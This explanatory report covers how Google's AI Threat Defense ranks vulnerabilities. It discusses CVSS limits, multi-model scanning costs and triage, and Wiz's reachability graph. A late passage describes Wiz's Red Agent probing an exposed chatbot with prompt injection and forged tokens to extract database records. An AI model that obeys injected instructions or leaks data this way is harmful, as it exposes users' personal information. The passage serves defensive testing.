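# How Google's AI Threat Defense ranks vulnerabilities, and the claim that rival AI tools overload security teams

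## What Google launched in May 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

Google AI Threat Defense is a security product for companies and governments. Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents out computing power and software, launched it on 27 May 2026. The product searches a customer's software and computer systems for flaws an attacker could use, ranks them, drafts repairs and watches for attacks in the meantime. Google built it mostly from things it already owned: the Gemini family of AI models, the cloud security company Wiz, a code-repairing AI agent called CodeMender and the incident-response firm Mandiant. *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary* (deSouza, 2026), by Google Cloud's chief operating officer, describes the product as a four-stage process: prepare, scan and prioritize, remediate, and monitor.

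The ranking matters because AI models now find flaws much faster than people repair them. In an interview for Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, said that finding a flaw takes minutes to days, while writing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days. Security teams therefore have to choose which flaws to fix first. Google argues that attackers have sped up as well, and Google Cloud's sales e-book, *AI Threat Defense*, gives a mean time to exploit of 1.6 days. That average covers only "weaponized" vulnerabilities, the ones for which somebody has built an attack, so it doesn't mean that a typical flaw is attacked within two days.

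Before Google's launch, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April 2026, and OpenAI had launched its own security effort, Daybreak, earlier in May. The day after Google's launch, Futurum Group analysts Montenegro and Ashley (2026), in *Can Google's AI Threat Defense Set the Pace for Enterprise Cyber Defense?*, credited Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security programme, with showing that a frontier model (one of the most capable and expensive available) could find thousands of zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. They also pointed to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive OpenAI model for vetted security teams. In their view, the two labs supply raw capability and leave customers and security vendors to fit it into daily work, while Google wants to do that integration itself. They thought Google's plan was more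 ambitious and harder to carry out.

### The four components

AI Threat Defense uses Gemini for reading and reasoning. deSouza also promises "other frontier models", arguing that no single model finds everything the others find. Customers access the models through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud's service for running AI agents.

Wiz maps what a company runs in the cloud, how the pieces connect and which of them face the internet. It works on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds as well as Google's. Google (2025) announced on 18 March 2025 that it had agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion in cash. American regulators cleared the deal in November 2025 and European regulators in February 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Wiz Joins Google Cloud as Landmark Acquisition Closes* (2026). Google (2026) announced the completed purchase on 11 March 2026, eleven weeks before AI Threat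 Defense appeared. News reports are muddled about when the purchase happened; The Stack, for instance, wrote in July 2026 of a "2025 Wiz merger", though 2025 is the year of the agreement.

CodeMender comes from Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) presented it in October 2025 as early research. It consists of a language model inside a harness, the software that supplies prompts, tools and a fixed order of work. According to Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, the agent scans code for vulnerabilities or takes a list from another scanner. It verifies them by building the program and trying to attack it, then writes and tests a patch. A developer must approve each patch before it enters the codebase.

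Mandiant investigates computer break-ins and has been owned by Google since 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Google AI Threat Defense targets attackers using AI to find flaws faster*. It contributes knowledge of how attackers behave, along with response plans for tasks such as handling a sudden surge of critical flaws or rolling out AI-written patches without overwhelming engineers.

### One flaw in an online shop

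A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use. Suppose an online shop lets customers upload a photograph when they return a damaged item, and it resizes the photographs with code from a free library that thousands of other sites use. The library mishandles one rare image format, and an attacker who uploads a specially built file can make the shop's server run any command.

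When a scanner or an AI model reports the flaw, the report is a **finding**, which is unconfirmed until somebody checks it. Suppose the same scan flags the shop's search box because customers might be able to insert database commands through it. If a developer checks and sees that the shop already handles search text safely, that finding is a **false positive**, meaning there was no vulnerability. A real flaw on a machine that no attacker can reach is a true finding, but it can probably wait. A tool can be good at filtering out false positives and still be bad at identifying which true findings can wait.

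**Triage** means deciding whether a finding is real, how serious it is and who must act. For the photo library, this involves confirming that the shop runs the affected version, working out what an intruder could reach from the server, and finding the developer who looks after the returns page.

An **alert** is a warning of possible attack activity in a running system. If monitoring software detects the shop's server opening a command line seconds after someone uploads a photograph, it raises an alert. A company may have ten thousand findings and no alerts. Security teams triage alerts too. According to a Google figure reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), one of the company's AI agents processed more than 5 million alerts in a year. In the launch post, deSouza calls findings "alerts" when complaining that other model providers hand over unprioritized lists of them.

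Once the library's maintainers disclose the flaw, it normally receives a **CVE** (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. For example, *Responding to core PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619* (Betz and Popa, 2026) is a Google notice about critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many web applications. The identifier contains a year and a serial number but doesn't show how dangerous the flaw is. Flaws in code that the shop's own developers wrote usually don't get a CVE, because nobody else runs that code. This limits any ranking built on CVE data, since much of the code an AI scanner reads is private.

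### Why a severity score cannot set the order

**CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10 based on its technical traits. In version 3.1, the base score for a flaw like the one in the photo library is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal. The first part covers how easy the attack is. This attack works over a network, under ordinary conditions, without an account or a victim's help, and the standard's weights for those four traits give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9. The second part covers the damage. The attacker can read, alter and shut down everything on the server, which gives 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.9. The total is 9.8, in the "critical" band. If the attack required an ordinary user's account, the score would be 8.8.

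The calculation doesn't include anything about the shop, so the flaw scores 9.8 on every machine that runs the library, whether at the shop or in another organisation. Suppose the shop also runs the library on a warehouse server that staff use when photographing stock, and that server has no internet connection. A list sorted by score ranks it level with the shop's public server, even though strangers can only reach the public one. CVSS lets an organisation adjust the score for its own environment, but someone has to do this for each machine, and the published number is usually the base score.

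Low scores can mislead too. The shop might have a forgotten debugging page that reveals the names of internal machines (5.3 on the same scale), and a second modest flaw that lets outsiders relay requests through the shop's server. Neither flaw would rank near the top of a list, but together they would give an outsider a route to the warehouse server and its 9.8 flaw. deSouza says frontier models can uncover such chains of lower-severity flaws.

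Attackers also exploit flaws with medium or low severity ratings. Hive Pro's *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report 2025* counts 32 such CVEs. Percentages elsewhere in the report imply a total of about 256 exploited CVEs, so a team that works only on "high" and "critical" flaws would miss roughly one in eight, which is a lot. Hive Pro sells security software, so it has an interest in finding that scores alone fall short.

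The score also doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. To find out, defenders check lists of **known exploited vulnerabilities** (KEV), which are flaws that attackers have demonstrably used. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and the company VulnCheck each keep one. If criminals use the photo-library flaw against another retailer and an investigator reports it, the flaw can be added to a KEV list. Its CVSS base score would stay at 9.8, but the case for fixing it today would be much stronger.

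Very few vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of exploitation for 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026, or 1.4 for every hundred CVEs. The Next Web reported that the number of published CVEs had grown by 45% from the previous six months, while the number known to be exploited had grown by 10%. If a team promises to fix everything above a certain score, its workload may therefore grow much faster than attacks do. The KEV figure is a minimum because it leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or reported. A flaw also joins the list only after attackers have used it, which is too late to help the first victim.

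### The shop's flaw in the four stages

In the **prepare** stage, Wiz maps the shop's applications, machines and user accounts, and what an outsider can reach. The aim is to remove unnecessary access before patching starts. If the warehouse server had a public address by mistake, the company would remove the address, whether or not the server had any known flaw. An AI agent in Wiz also simulates attacks to test which exposures an intruder could use.

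The second stage, **scan and prioritize**, should find the photo library. AI models read the code, and Wiz then adds data about where each copy of the library runs, such as one on a public server next to customer data and another in the warehouse. The copy on the public server should rank first. Google's materials differ on which stage includes the ranking. Its e-book calls the second stage "Scan" and lists "Prioritize findings based on reachability and business impact" under the first. The product seems to rank at least twice, first the exposures it detects from outside and then the flaws it finds in code.

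To **remediate** a flaw, Wiz traces it to a code repository and the developer responsible for that code, and CodeMender drafts and tests a fix. For the shop, this might mean updating the library to a repaired version and making any edits the returns page needs to keep working. The developer reviews the proposed fix and accepts or rejects it.

**Monitor** covers the period before the patch is in place, and the systems that nobody can patch. Google describes AI agents that study a vulnerability, simulate an attack on it and write a detection rule, so that an attempt on the shop's upload page raises an alert. Google's showcase customer here is the bank Morgan Stanley. In a July issue of the newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, deSouza (2026) credits the bank with cutting its mean time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A fall from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is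 about 97%, so either the two figures measure different things or one of them is wrong. Neither shows whether the product ranks vulnerabilities correctly, because both concern the speed of detecting threats.

### What customers could use at launch, and what they can use now

AI Threat Defense combined products of very different maturity. Wiz and Mandiant already had paying customers in May 2026. CodeMender was further behind. In the launch post, Google wrote that customers "will be testing" it, but used the present tense to describe the fixes it generates.

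Eight weeks later, on 21 July, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) announced in *Now in preview* that Google was widening access to CodeMender. Google Cloud customers could now use it in preview, meaning they could try it before Google declared it generally available. Two features described in May were still missing. CodeMender ran only on Gemini models, with support for other companies' frontier models due "later this year", and Wiz could not yet call CodeMender to scan code, though that link was "coming soon". The missing link matters for the ranking because Wiz holds the information about which applications deserve a scan first. Google had also only just begun connecting its threat intelligence, the evidence about what attackers are doing, to the Wiz tool that maps a customer's exposed systems.

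Since then Google has offered CodeMender in two tiers. In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program, which gives governments, operators of critical infrastructure and other trusted partners CodeMender and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model specialised for security work. Google said the program had more than 650 participants. Other Google Cloud customers can run CodeMender with publicly available models.

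CodeMender was still in preview on 5 November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats*. By then customers could confine its trial attacks to an isolated virtual machine, require human approval before it ran commands, and limit a scan to files that had changed since the last one. Wiz had added its own AI code scanner, also in preview, which connects weaknesses in code to the systems where the code runs. Teams could send the scanner's results to CodeMender for repair. Together, the two tools provide the link between code and cloud that Google described in May.

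The most recent expansion is in Japan, where Google Cloud promised government bodies, banks and infrastructure operators on 17 November that they would get priority access to CodeMender and to a newer security model, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber. According to unwire.hk's *Google 防禦 AI 優先供日本政府 銀行及重要基建可率先使用* (2026), not all of the institutions have deployed the tools, and Google gave no dates for when each would start.

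## Deciding what to scan and which AI models to use

Google's ranking starts before any model has found a flaw, when a company decides which of its code to deep scan. It has to choose because a deep scan, in which an AI model reads code closely and follows data through it, is slow and costs money each time. In the launch post, deSouza concedes that deep scans are hard to run continuously on everything a company owns. *Vulnerability management with AI*, Google Cloud's guide for customers, adds that too much scanning can overwhelm the people who triage the findings.

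### Choosing the code that gets a deep scan

The guide has customers list all their code repositories and weigh four things about each:

- **Public accessibility.** Can outsiders get the source code or the compiled program? Google Cloud thinks that compiling code no longer hides much, because language models can help an attacker work out what a program does.
- **Programming language.** C and C++ are memory-unsafe, meaning that a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Go, Rust, Java and Python prevent most such mistakes.
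- **Privileges.** How much is the code allowed to do on the machine where it runs?
- **Sensitivity.** What data or systems does the code have to reach?

The online shop's photo library does badly on most of these. Anyone can read its source, and it runs on a server next to customer data. If it is written in C, a malformed image could plausibly corrupt memory and give an attacker control of the server.

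The guide recommends deep scans for code that is publicly accessible, memory-unsafe, highly privileged and in contact with very sensitive data. These criteria make more sense as factors that each raise a repository's priority than as conditions that must all be met, though the guide gives no weights for combining them. Requiring all four would exclude a lot of code. The shop's login page, for example, might be private code in Java, and a logic error there could still expose every customer's orders. deSouza's own list doesn't include programming language as a criterion. It covers internet-facing and customer-facing applications, sensitive data flows, login and permission checks, privileged services and other business-critical systems.

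Wiz supplies many of the facts used to decide what to scan. Its inventory records whether an asset is public and whether it handles untrusted input. Its service catalog groups assets into business services, such as billing, each with a named owner. Another Wiz tool checks whether code runs in production, since scanning a repository that nobody has deployed can usually wait.

Google Cloud also suggests asking whether old components need scanning at all, since a company may do better to retire them. A company that has fallen behind on patches should update its outdated libraries first. Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026), a white paper on its own defences, lists the order used inside Google: security-critical libraries and infrastructure, Google's open-source software, its other in-house code, third-party open-source software, compiled programs and finally firmware.

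Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later. If the shop's forgotten debugging page is missing from the inventory, no deep scan will read its code, and the later steps can't rank any flaws the scan would have found.

### Cheap scans everywhere, expensive scans where they matter

Google addresses the cost problem with two tiers of scanning. Lighter, faster models cover everything continuously, and frontier models examine the riskiest applications and findings. Wiz's *Defending at Machine-Speed* compares the two to radar and x-rays. Google's descriptions of the lighter tier differ slightly. deSouza describes light AI models, while Google Cloud's guide describes "baseline scans" that rely on conventional tools, which look for common coding errors, passwords left in code and outdated libraries. A customer could reasonably run both.

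Google says it works this way itself, with an explicit budget for tokens, the fragments of text AI companies use to meter their models. In *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure*, Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan (2026) describe agents that scan every change to hundreds of millions of lines of infrastructure code. They say the system stops hundreds of vulnerabilities each month from reaching the codebase or production.

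To see where the savings come from, suppose the shop's parent company has 200 repositories of similar size, and that a light model costs $20 per repository and a frontier model costs $120. Both prices are invented.

| Plan for one round of scanning | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model on everything | 200 × $120 | $24,000 |
| Light model on everything, frontier model on the 10 riskiest | 200 × $20 + 10 × $120 | $5,200 |
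| The same, but with three frontier models run twice each | 200 × $20 + 10 × $120 × 6 | $11,200 |

The company pays less than half the price of one frontier pass over everything, even with six deep passes over the riskiest code. It can save more by having CodeMender scan only changed files. If a twentieth of the code has changed, the cost of the light tier drops from $4,000 to about $200.

Actual prices are harder to predict. Google Cloud bills CodeMender by the token, and the tool shows a running count, so customers learn what a repository costs to scan mostly by scanning it. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, the restricted security model Google announced in July 2026, had no public price at launch.

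The invented six-to-one cost ratio is close to what researchers paid in a real test. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, built a scanner at IBM Research that turns past security fixes into rules and asks a model whether a piece of code breaks one. They tried several models on the same 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, a Python image library much like the one in the shop example. A pass with the small model GPT-5 mini cost about $161 and produced 134 findings on average. A single pass with GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and produced 127.

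A team could buy five GPT-5 mini passes for the price of that one GPT-5.5 pass, and together they would report about 208 different findings. This is good evidence for the cheap tier, but Wu and colleagues didn't confirm the findings by running the code. They also split the work into narrow questions about one place at a time, whereas deep scans are supposed to find logic errors and chains of flaws that run through a whole program. A small model may well do worse at that.

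### Whether different models find different flaws

deSouza makes two claims for using several models. One is that strengths vary by task, so that the best model for application logic may not be the best for cloud configuration. The other is that no single model finds everything the others find. The second claim is stronger, and success rates alone can't settle it, because two models that each solve 40% of a test may have solved the same 40%.

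Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* describes a test of AI models on 257 challenges covering five kinds of task: finding unknown flaws, recognising known kinds of flaw in code, and attacking programming interfaces (APIs), websites and cloud systems. Wiz paired the models with different harnesses, which it calls agents. It gave each pairing three attempts at each challenge and counted the best one. The tests ran in containers without internet access, and software rather than another AI model scored the results.

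Different models lead in different areas on the leaderboard in Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*. Claude Opus 4.6 leads on code with 49.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 on APIs with 90%, both running in Anthropic's Claude Code agent. Gemini 3 Pro, running in Google's Gemini CLI, leads on cloud systems with 40%, and three pairings of model and agent tie for first on websites at 51.6%. But there are only 20 cloud challenges, so Gemini 3 Pro's lead over the runners-up, which scored 35%, is a single challenge.

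The overall ranking is best ignored because it seems to contain an error. Wiz defines the overall score as an average across areas, but for four of the newer entries it equals the code score. Google also owns Wiz, which could bias the results, though a rival's model scores highest in several columns.

The agent's large effect on scores is a bigger problem for the claim about models. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 49.4% on code in Claude Code and 12.3% in Gemini CLI. Wiz's technical report, *The AI Offensive Security Benchmark*, shows that changing the agent can change the same model's score by more than 40 percentage points. Some of a model's apparent skill at a task therefore comes from the software around it. Google's white paper calls this software, the harness, even more critical than the models.

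The best evidence on overlap comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), who work for neither Google nor Wiz. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, they ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent twice on about 150 files from a real product, a gateway that passes requests to language models. Its flaws weren't public at the time, so the models couldn't have memorised them from security notices. Each model rechecked its own findings. The researchers then merged duplicates, had a model from a different family review anything new, and required a working demonstration before counting a new flaw as confirmed.

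All the runs together found 265 confirmed security flaws. The best combination, built on the Chinese model GLM-5.3, found 160 of them (60%) over its two runs. So deSouza is right that no single model found everything, at least on this codebase. The overlap was still large, since only 38 flaws (14%) came from just one model. The 60% also depends on the number of models tested. A company that uses three models won't find everything that 24 did, so its best model will appear to find a larger share of the flaws.

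The results for individual models don't line up neatly with Google's two tiers:

| Model | Confirmed security flaws per run | False reports | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.5 | 12.8% | $2.90 |

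GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model, found more flaws than the expensive GPT-5.6 Sol, at about an eighth of the cost per flaw. Sol produced fewer false reports, which may be worth the extra money when people's time is scarce. Google's own light model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the highest cost per confirmed flaw of all 24 combinations, although Google sells light models as the economical option. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran it in a minimal agent, while they ran the GPT and Claude models in agents from those models' makers. Gemini 3.5 Flash might do better inside Google's CodeMender.

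Google's figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber are more flattering. Popa and Flynn (2026) argue in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* that many cheap calls can explore more paths through a program than one expensive call, and on one benchmark they let CodeMender call the model up to five times for each report. In a test on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Flash Cyber found 55 different confirmed issues, against 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both other models missed ten of the 55, which fits the claim that models complement each other, but at least one of them found the remaining 45.

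Combining tools has limits too. Wu and colleagues tested four scanning systems on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, in which 64 flaws were later disclosed. Their own system did best, finding 33 in its stronger configuration. Together, the systems found 43 and missed the other 21.

Older research is split on whether combining models helps. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each of five models caught vulnerable code that others missed, as did versions of one model saved at different points in its training. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 vulnerabilities and found only two cases in which one model fixed something that all the others could not, so combining models would have added little. That study is weaker evidence here because it tested repair rather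 than discovery, and several of its models were small or old.

On balance, the evidence supports using more than one model but doesn't show that they need to come from different companies. Even when CodeMender offered only Gemini models in July, Viernickel presented the choice among them as a way to balance cost, speed and depth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

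### Why running the same model again finds more

A second run of the same model on the same code can also turn up new findings. Language models choose their words partly at random, and in an agent those words determine which file to open next or whether to pursue a suspicious line. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if a run involves L decisions, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, the chance that two runs match throughout is at most κ to the power L. With 200 decisions and κ at 0.99, that limit is about 13%. The findings vary less than the decisions do, because two runs can make different decisions and still produce the same report.

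Repeated scans with the same model vary quite a lot. Wu and colleagues scanned Pillow ten times with GPT-5 mini and identical settings. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the ten runs together reported 243 different ones, and only 56 appeared every time. On average, the second run added 32 findings and the third added 18, with smaller gains after that. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also found that no model gave consistent results over three attempts, and it recommends repeated runs. According to its white paper, Google reruns the same version of a model because the results differ.

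More findings don't necessarily mean many more real flaws. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that its maintainers later disclosed. A typical GPT-5 mini run reported only one of them, while ten runs together reported four. But more runs could not have recovered 16 of the 21, because the scanner had no suitable rule for them or had filtered them out before the model saw them.

Findings that appear in only some runs also seem to be more doubtful. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five Claude configurations five times each on ten small JavaScript projects and compared the results with those of Snyk's conventional scanner. Of the 158 findings that the scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the 161 that it didn't report appeared only once. Snyk sells the scanner used for comparison, and some of the findings it didn't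 report were probably real, so these figures measure consistency better than accuracy.

### The extra triage this creates

Each added model or pass also reports flaws the team already knows about. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna found 105 confirmed flaws in its first run. Its second run found 106, of which 81 were repeats and 25 were new, and also produced about a dozen false reports. Over all 48 runs, the models reported confirmed security flaws 3,352 times, an average of nearly 13 times for each of the 265 flaws.

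Removing the repeats takes work because two models may describe the same mistake in different words or blame different lines, and a single report may bundle several mistakes together. Galea Curmi and Wilde call matching findings the hardest part of scaling up their study, and their costs per flaw exclude both this step and the later review. Google's central records, which list the model and version behind each finding, should help with tracking, but somebody still has to decide whether two findings describe the same flaw.

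People's time can easily cost more than the scans. In the example of the shop's parent company, suppose each deep pass over a repository returns 20 findings and a person needs 20 minutes to triage each one (both numbers are invented). Triaging the findings from one pass over the ten riskiest repositories would take about 67 hours. Six passes would take 400 hours if nobody removed duplicates first, and the light tier's findings would add to that.

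Google's multi-model design makes the initial list of findings longer, even though Google complains about rivals' lists. Wiz admits that AI can produce a "deluge of findings", and it also accepts findings from outside tools such as Mythos. Whether customers end up with less work depends on how much the later steps remove. Automated testing doesn't clear the whole list. When Wu and colleagues scanned 14 software projects, they had 2,933 findings after removing duplicates and did not test 808 of them.

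Keeping only the findings that several models or runs agree on would have discarded the 38 confirmed flaws in Galea Curmi and Wilde's data that only one model found. Runs can also agree on a false finding. In one of Snyk's test projects, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the project had no database, and the function in question only printed the query and returned an empty list.

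## Checking whether a flaw can be reached and exploited

The scans leave a company with a long list of findings, and the code alone rarely shows which ones an attacker could use. Google relies mostly on Wiz to determine this. Wiz's *AI Threat Readiness Pillar 1* splits the task into three questions: can an attacker get to the flawed component (reachability), can they compromise it (exploitability), and what would happen if they did (business impact)? Wiz answers the first and last mainly from a map of the customer's systems. For exploitability, it also sends an AI agent to attack those systems.

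### How a finding gets onto the map

The map is the **Wiz Security Graph**, a network of points, called nodes, joined by links. The nodes include code repositories, machines, data stores and identities (the accounts and roles under which people and programs act). The links record which nodes can reach which others. For example, the internet can reach a machine, the machine runs under a role, and the role can read a database. An attack path is a route along the links from an entry point to something of value.

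Wiz's *What is reachability analysis in cloud security?* gives an example from Amazon's cloud. Traffic from the internet arrives at a public load balancer, which passes it to a container (a packaged program) with a known flaw. The container runs under a role that can open a database of customer records. The path exists only if Wiz is right about all four links.

A code scanner's finding contains only a file, a line and a suspected mistake. Wiz attaches the finding to the graph by tracing the code from the repository to the pipeline that builds it, then to the registry that stores the finished container image, and finally to the machines that run the image. In the online shop, Wiz would link a finding in the photo library to both the public server and the warehouse server, which have very different surroundings. Wiz does the same with findings from outside tools.

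Wiz has called its AI code scanner both AI-SAST and AI Code Scans. Static application security testing (SAST) examines code without running it. A triage agent reads the code around each SAST finding and either explains why an attacker could exploit it or marks it as a likely false positive. According to Wiz's *AI SAST*, AI triage also removes duplicates and groups hundreds of similar alerts under a few root causes, which would help with the repeated findings from using several models and passes.

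The graph is most useful for finding a **toxic combination**, Wiz's name for several risks that might be tolerable separately but together give an attacker a serious opening. Wiz's *Vulnerability Prioritization* gives the example of a container with a medium-severity flaw. The container faces the internet, has the flawed package loaded in memory, and runs under a role with near-administrator access to a database of personal data. A list sorted by severity would rank that flaw near the middle.

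The guide's real example is the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, which no single top-rated CVE explains. A badly configured web firewall let the attacker reach an internal Amazon service that issues temporary credentials, and the role behind those credentials had too much access.

Wiz's *The anatomy of a Toxic Combination of Risk* rates an "Issue" as critical, the top level of its list, only when the resource is very likely to be compromised and the business impact is significant. Wiz says this typically reduces tens of thousands of vulnerabilities to tens of critical attack paths.

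### The checks on code, exposure, permissions and data

Wiz first needs to know whether the code is running in production. It can partly determine this by tracing the code from its repository to a machine, and a sensor on the machine can show whether the flawed package is loaded in memory. Wiz lowers the priority of packages that are installed but not running. This is reasonable, though some programs load a component only when they need it. If the shop's software loads the code for the rare image format only when such a file arrives, the sensor could detect nothing for months until an attacker uploads one.

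Wiz checks whether the internet can reach the machine by reading the rules in firewalls, gateways and load balancers and working out their combined effect. A machine with a public address may still sit behind a firewall that blocks everything. Wiz treats the result as only potential exposure. A scanner then tries to connect from outside, records which ports respond and takes a screenshot of what a stranger would see.

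Permissions are harder to work out because one role can often take on another. The shop's server might be unable to read customer orders directly but be allowed to assume a reporting role that can. Wiz follows these chains and then checks whether the data at the end is sensitive.

The table applies the checks to three invented copies of the photo library, all with the same 9.8 flaw.

| Check | Public server | Warehouse server | Old test image |
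|---|---|---|---|
| Running in production? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reachable from the internet? | Yes | No | No |
| Permissions | Can read the order database | Can edit stock records | None |
| Data behind it | Customers' names and addresses | Photographs of stock | None |
| Simulated attack from outside | Succeeds | No route to try | Nothing to attack |
| Likely treatment | Fix now | Fix later | Delete the image |

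### Simulated attacks by the Red Agent

The Red Agent is an AI agent that attacks a customer's web applications and APIs. It first lists where they accept requests, using cloud settings, API documentation and a crawler that reads the code a website sends to browsers. Then it works out what each request is supposed to do, tries to misuse it, and adjusts its next attempt based on the response. When an attack works, the agent records the proof. Wiz turns the agent's high- and critical-severity findings into Issues, linked to the machines, roles and data involved (Wiz, 2026).

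The agent went into public preview in April 2026 and was generally available by August. Wiz, which sells the agent, says that during the preview it found more than 10,000 critical flaws that outsiders could exploit without logging in, and that 70% of the organisations using it discovered a high or critical vulnerability they hadn't known about. The figures include no comparison with a human tester or a rival product.

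Google uses the Red Agent to help sort the long lists of flaws from other companies' AI tools, including Anthropic's. The Red Agent runs partly on Anthropic's Claude Opus models, according to Wiz's *Red Agent and Claude Opus*.

Wiz also uses the agent to check findings from its AI code scanner. According to Wiz's *AI Threat Readiness Pillar 3*, the agent tests a suspected flaw end to end against the live system. This should work well for a missing login check on a public API. It's less clear how the agent would test a flaw in, say, a program that runs overnight and never accepts outside requests.

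### Google's example of a forgotten chatbot

Google Cloud's guide illustrates the process with a developer who wants to test a new chatbot with live data. The developer puts a prototype on Cloud Run, a Google service for running programs without managing servers, and lets anyone call it without logging in. They connect it to a temporary storage bucket holding a snapshot of real user data. After the test, they forget to delete the prototype and the bucket.

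The Red Agent detects the new web address and starts sending messages to the chatbot, which is connected to an API. It tries several attacks, including prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model will read). It finds a vulnerability and determines that an attacker could move from the chatbot into the storage bucket. The Security Graph then marks the vulnerability as a critical priority, and the company can shut the prototype down within minutes.

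The developer chose each setting on purpose, so there needn't be a CVE involved, and a list of flaws sorted by CVSS score might not include the prototype. The prototype probably wouldn't get a deep code scan either, because nobody would list a throwaway test among the company's most important repositories. The company can fix the problem without a patch by deleting the prototype and the bucket.

The example is hypothetical and rather convenient, but Wiz reports a similar real case. A chatbot that its owner had accidentally made public accepted made-up login tokens. The Red Agent used one to get in, then asked the chatbot for a list of the tables in its database and for their contents, which included real names and addresses. The graph connected the chatbot to the server it ran on, the server's role and the database.

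### Severe flaws that the system lowers

The same checks lower the ranking of some severe flaws. Wiz's standard example compares a flaw rated 9.8 on an internal machine cut off from other networks with one rated 7.5 on an internet-facing service with administrator permissions. Wiz says the two don't have the same priority, and the second is plainly more urgent.

Wiz's guide explains whether each signal raises or lowers a finding's priority, but not by how much. A sample scoring formula in *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's Mandiant, gives some idea of the sizes involved. An internet-facing machine with customer data gets 100 points for context, and an internal one without sensitive data gets 25. Context has a weight of 0.40, so this difference is worth 30 points in a final score out of 100. Technical severity has a weight of 0.20, so the gap between CVSS 9.8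 and 7.5 is worth only 4.6 points.

These checks can shorten the list of alerts a lot. Wiz Research examined high-priority alerts in four categories, and context removed more than half of them, according to Wiz's *The State of Cloud Risk 2026*. Wiz promises 60% to 80% fewer alerts in its reachability guide. But a filter that discarded alerts at random could shorten the list just as much, so these figures don't show that the findings ranked lower were safe to leave.

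### How Google ranks flaws in its own software

Internally, Google uses what it calls a Configuration Graph to rank vulnerabilities by accessibility and blast radius (how far the damage could spread), according to its white paper. Betz (2026), the chief information security officer of Google Cloud, describes the same priorities in the June *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. Google started with code that outsiders can reach and that has the largest blast radius, such as BoringSSL, its encryption library, and gVisor, which isolates containers from the machine they run on.

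Engineers normally make a change first where a mistake would do the least harm. For vulnerability work, Betz recommends starting instead with the foundational code that everything else depends on, while rolling out patches carefully and having a quick way to undo a bad one.

The Configuration Graph and the Wiz graph are both used to check whether an attacker can get in, but Google's examples suggest more emphasis on how widely the flawed code is used when judging damage. Wiz's examples are mostly about a particular machine's role and the data behind it. BoringSSL matters because a great many products contain it, regardless of the data each one holds. A large company with a login library shared by fifty applications would benefit more from Google's approach than the online shop would.

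The white paper doesn't explain how Google weighs accessibility against blast radius, so it's unclear whether a widely used component that outsiders can't reach would rank above a minor one that they can.

### When the map is incomplete or out of date

Wiz can't map an attack path through a machine that isn't in its inventory. According to its guide, attack paths will be incomplete if the inventory misses short-lived containers or automatically created servers. A finding might then look isolated only because the next step in the path is missing from the inventory.

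Wiz reads the cloud providers' own records, so it doesn't need software on every machine. It also searches from the outside for domains, addresses and APIs that the company may have forgotten. The Red Agent's crawler looks for undocumented test services too, and might find something like the shop's forgotten debugging page.

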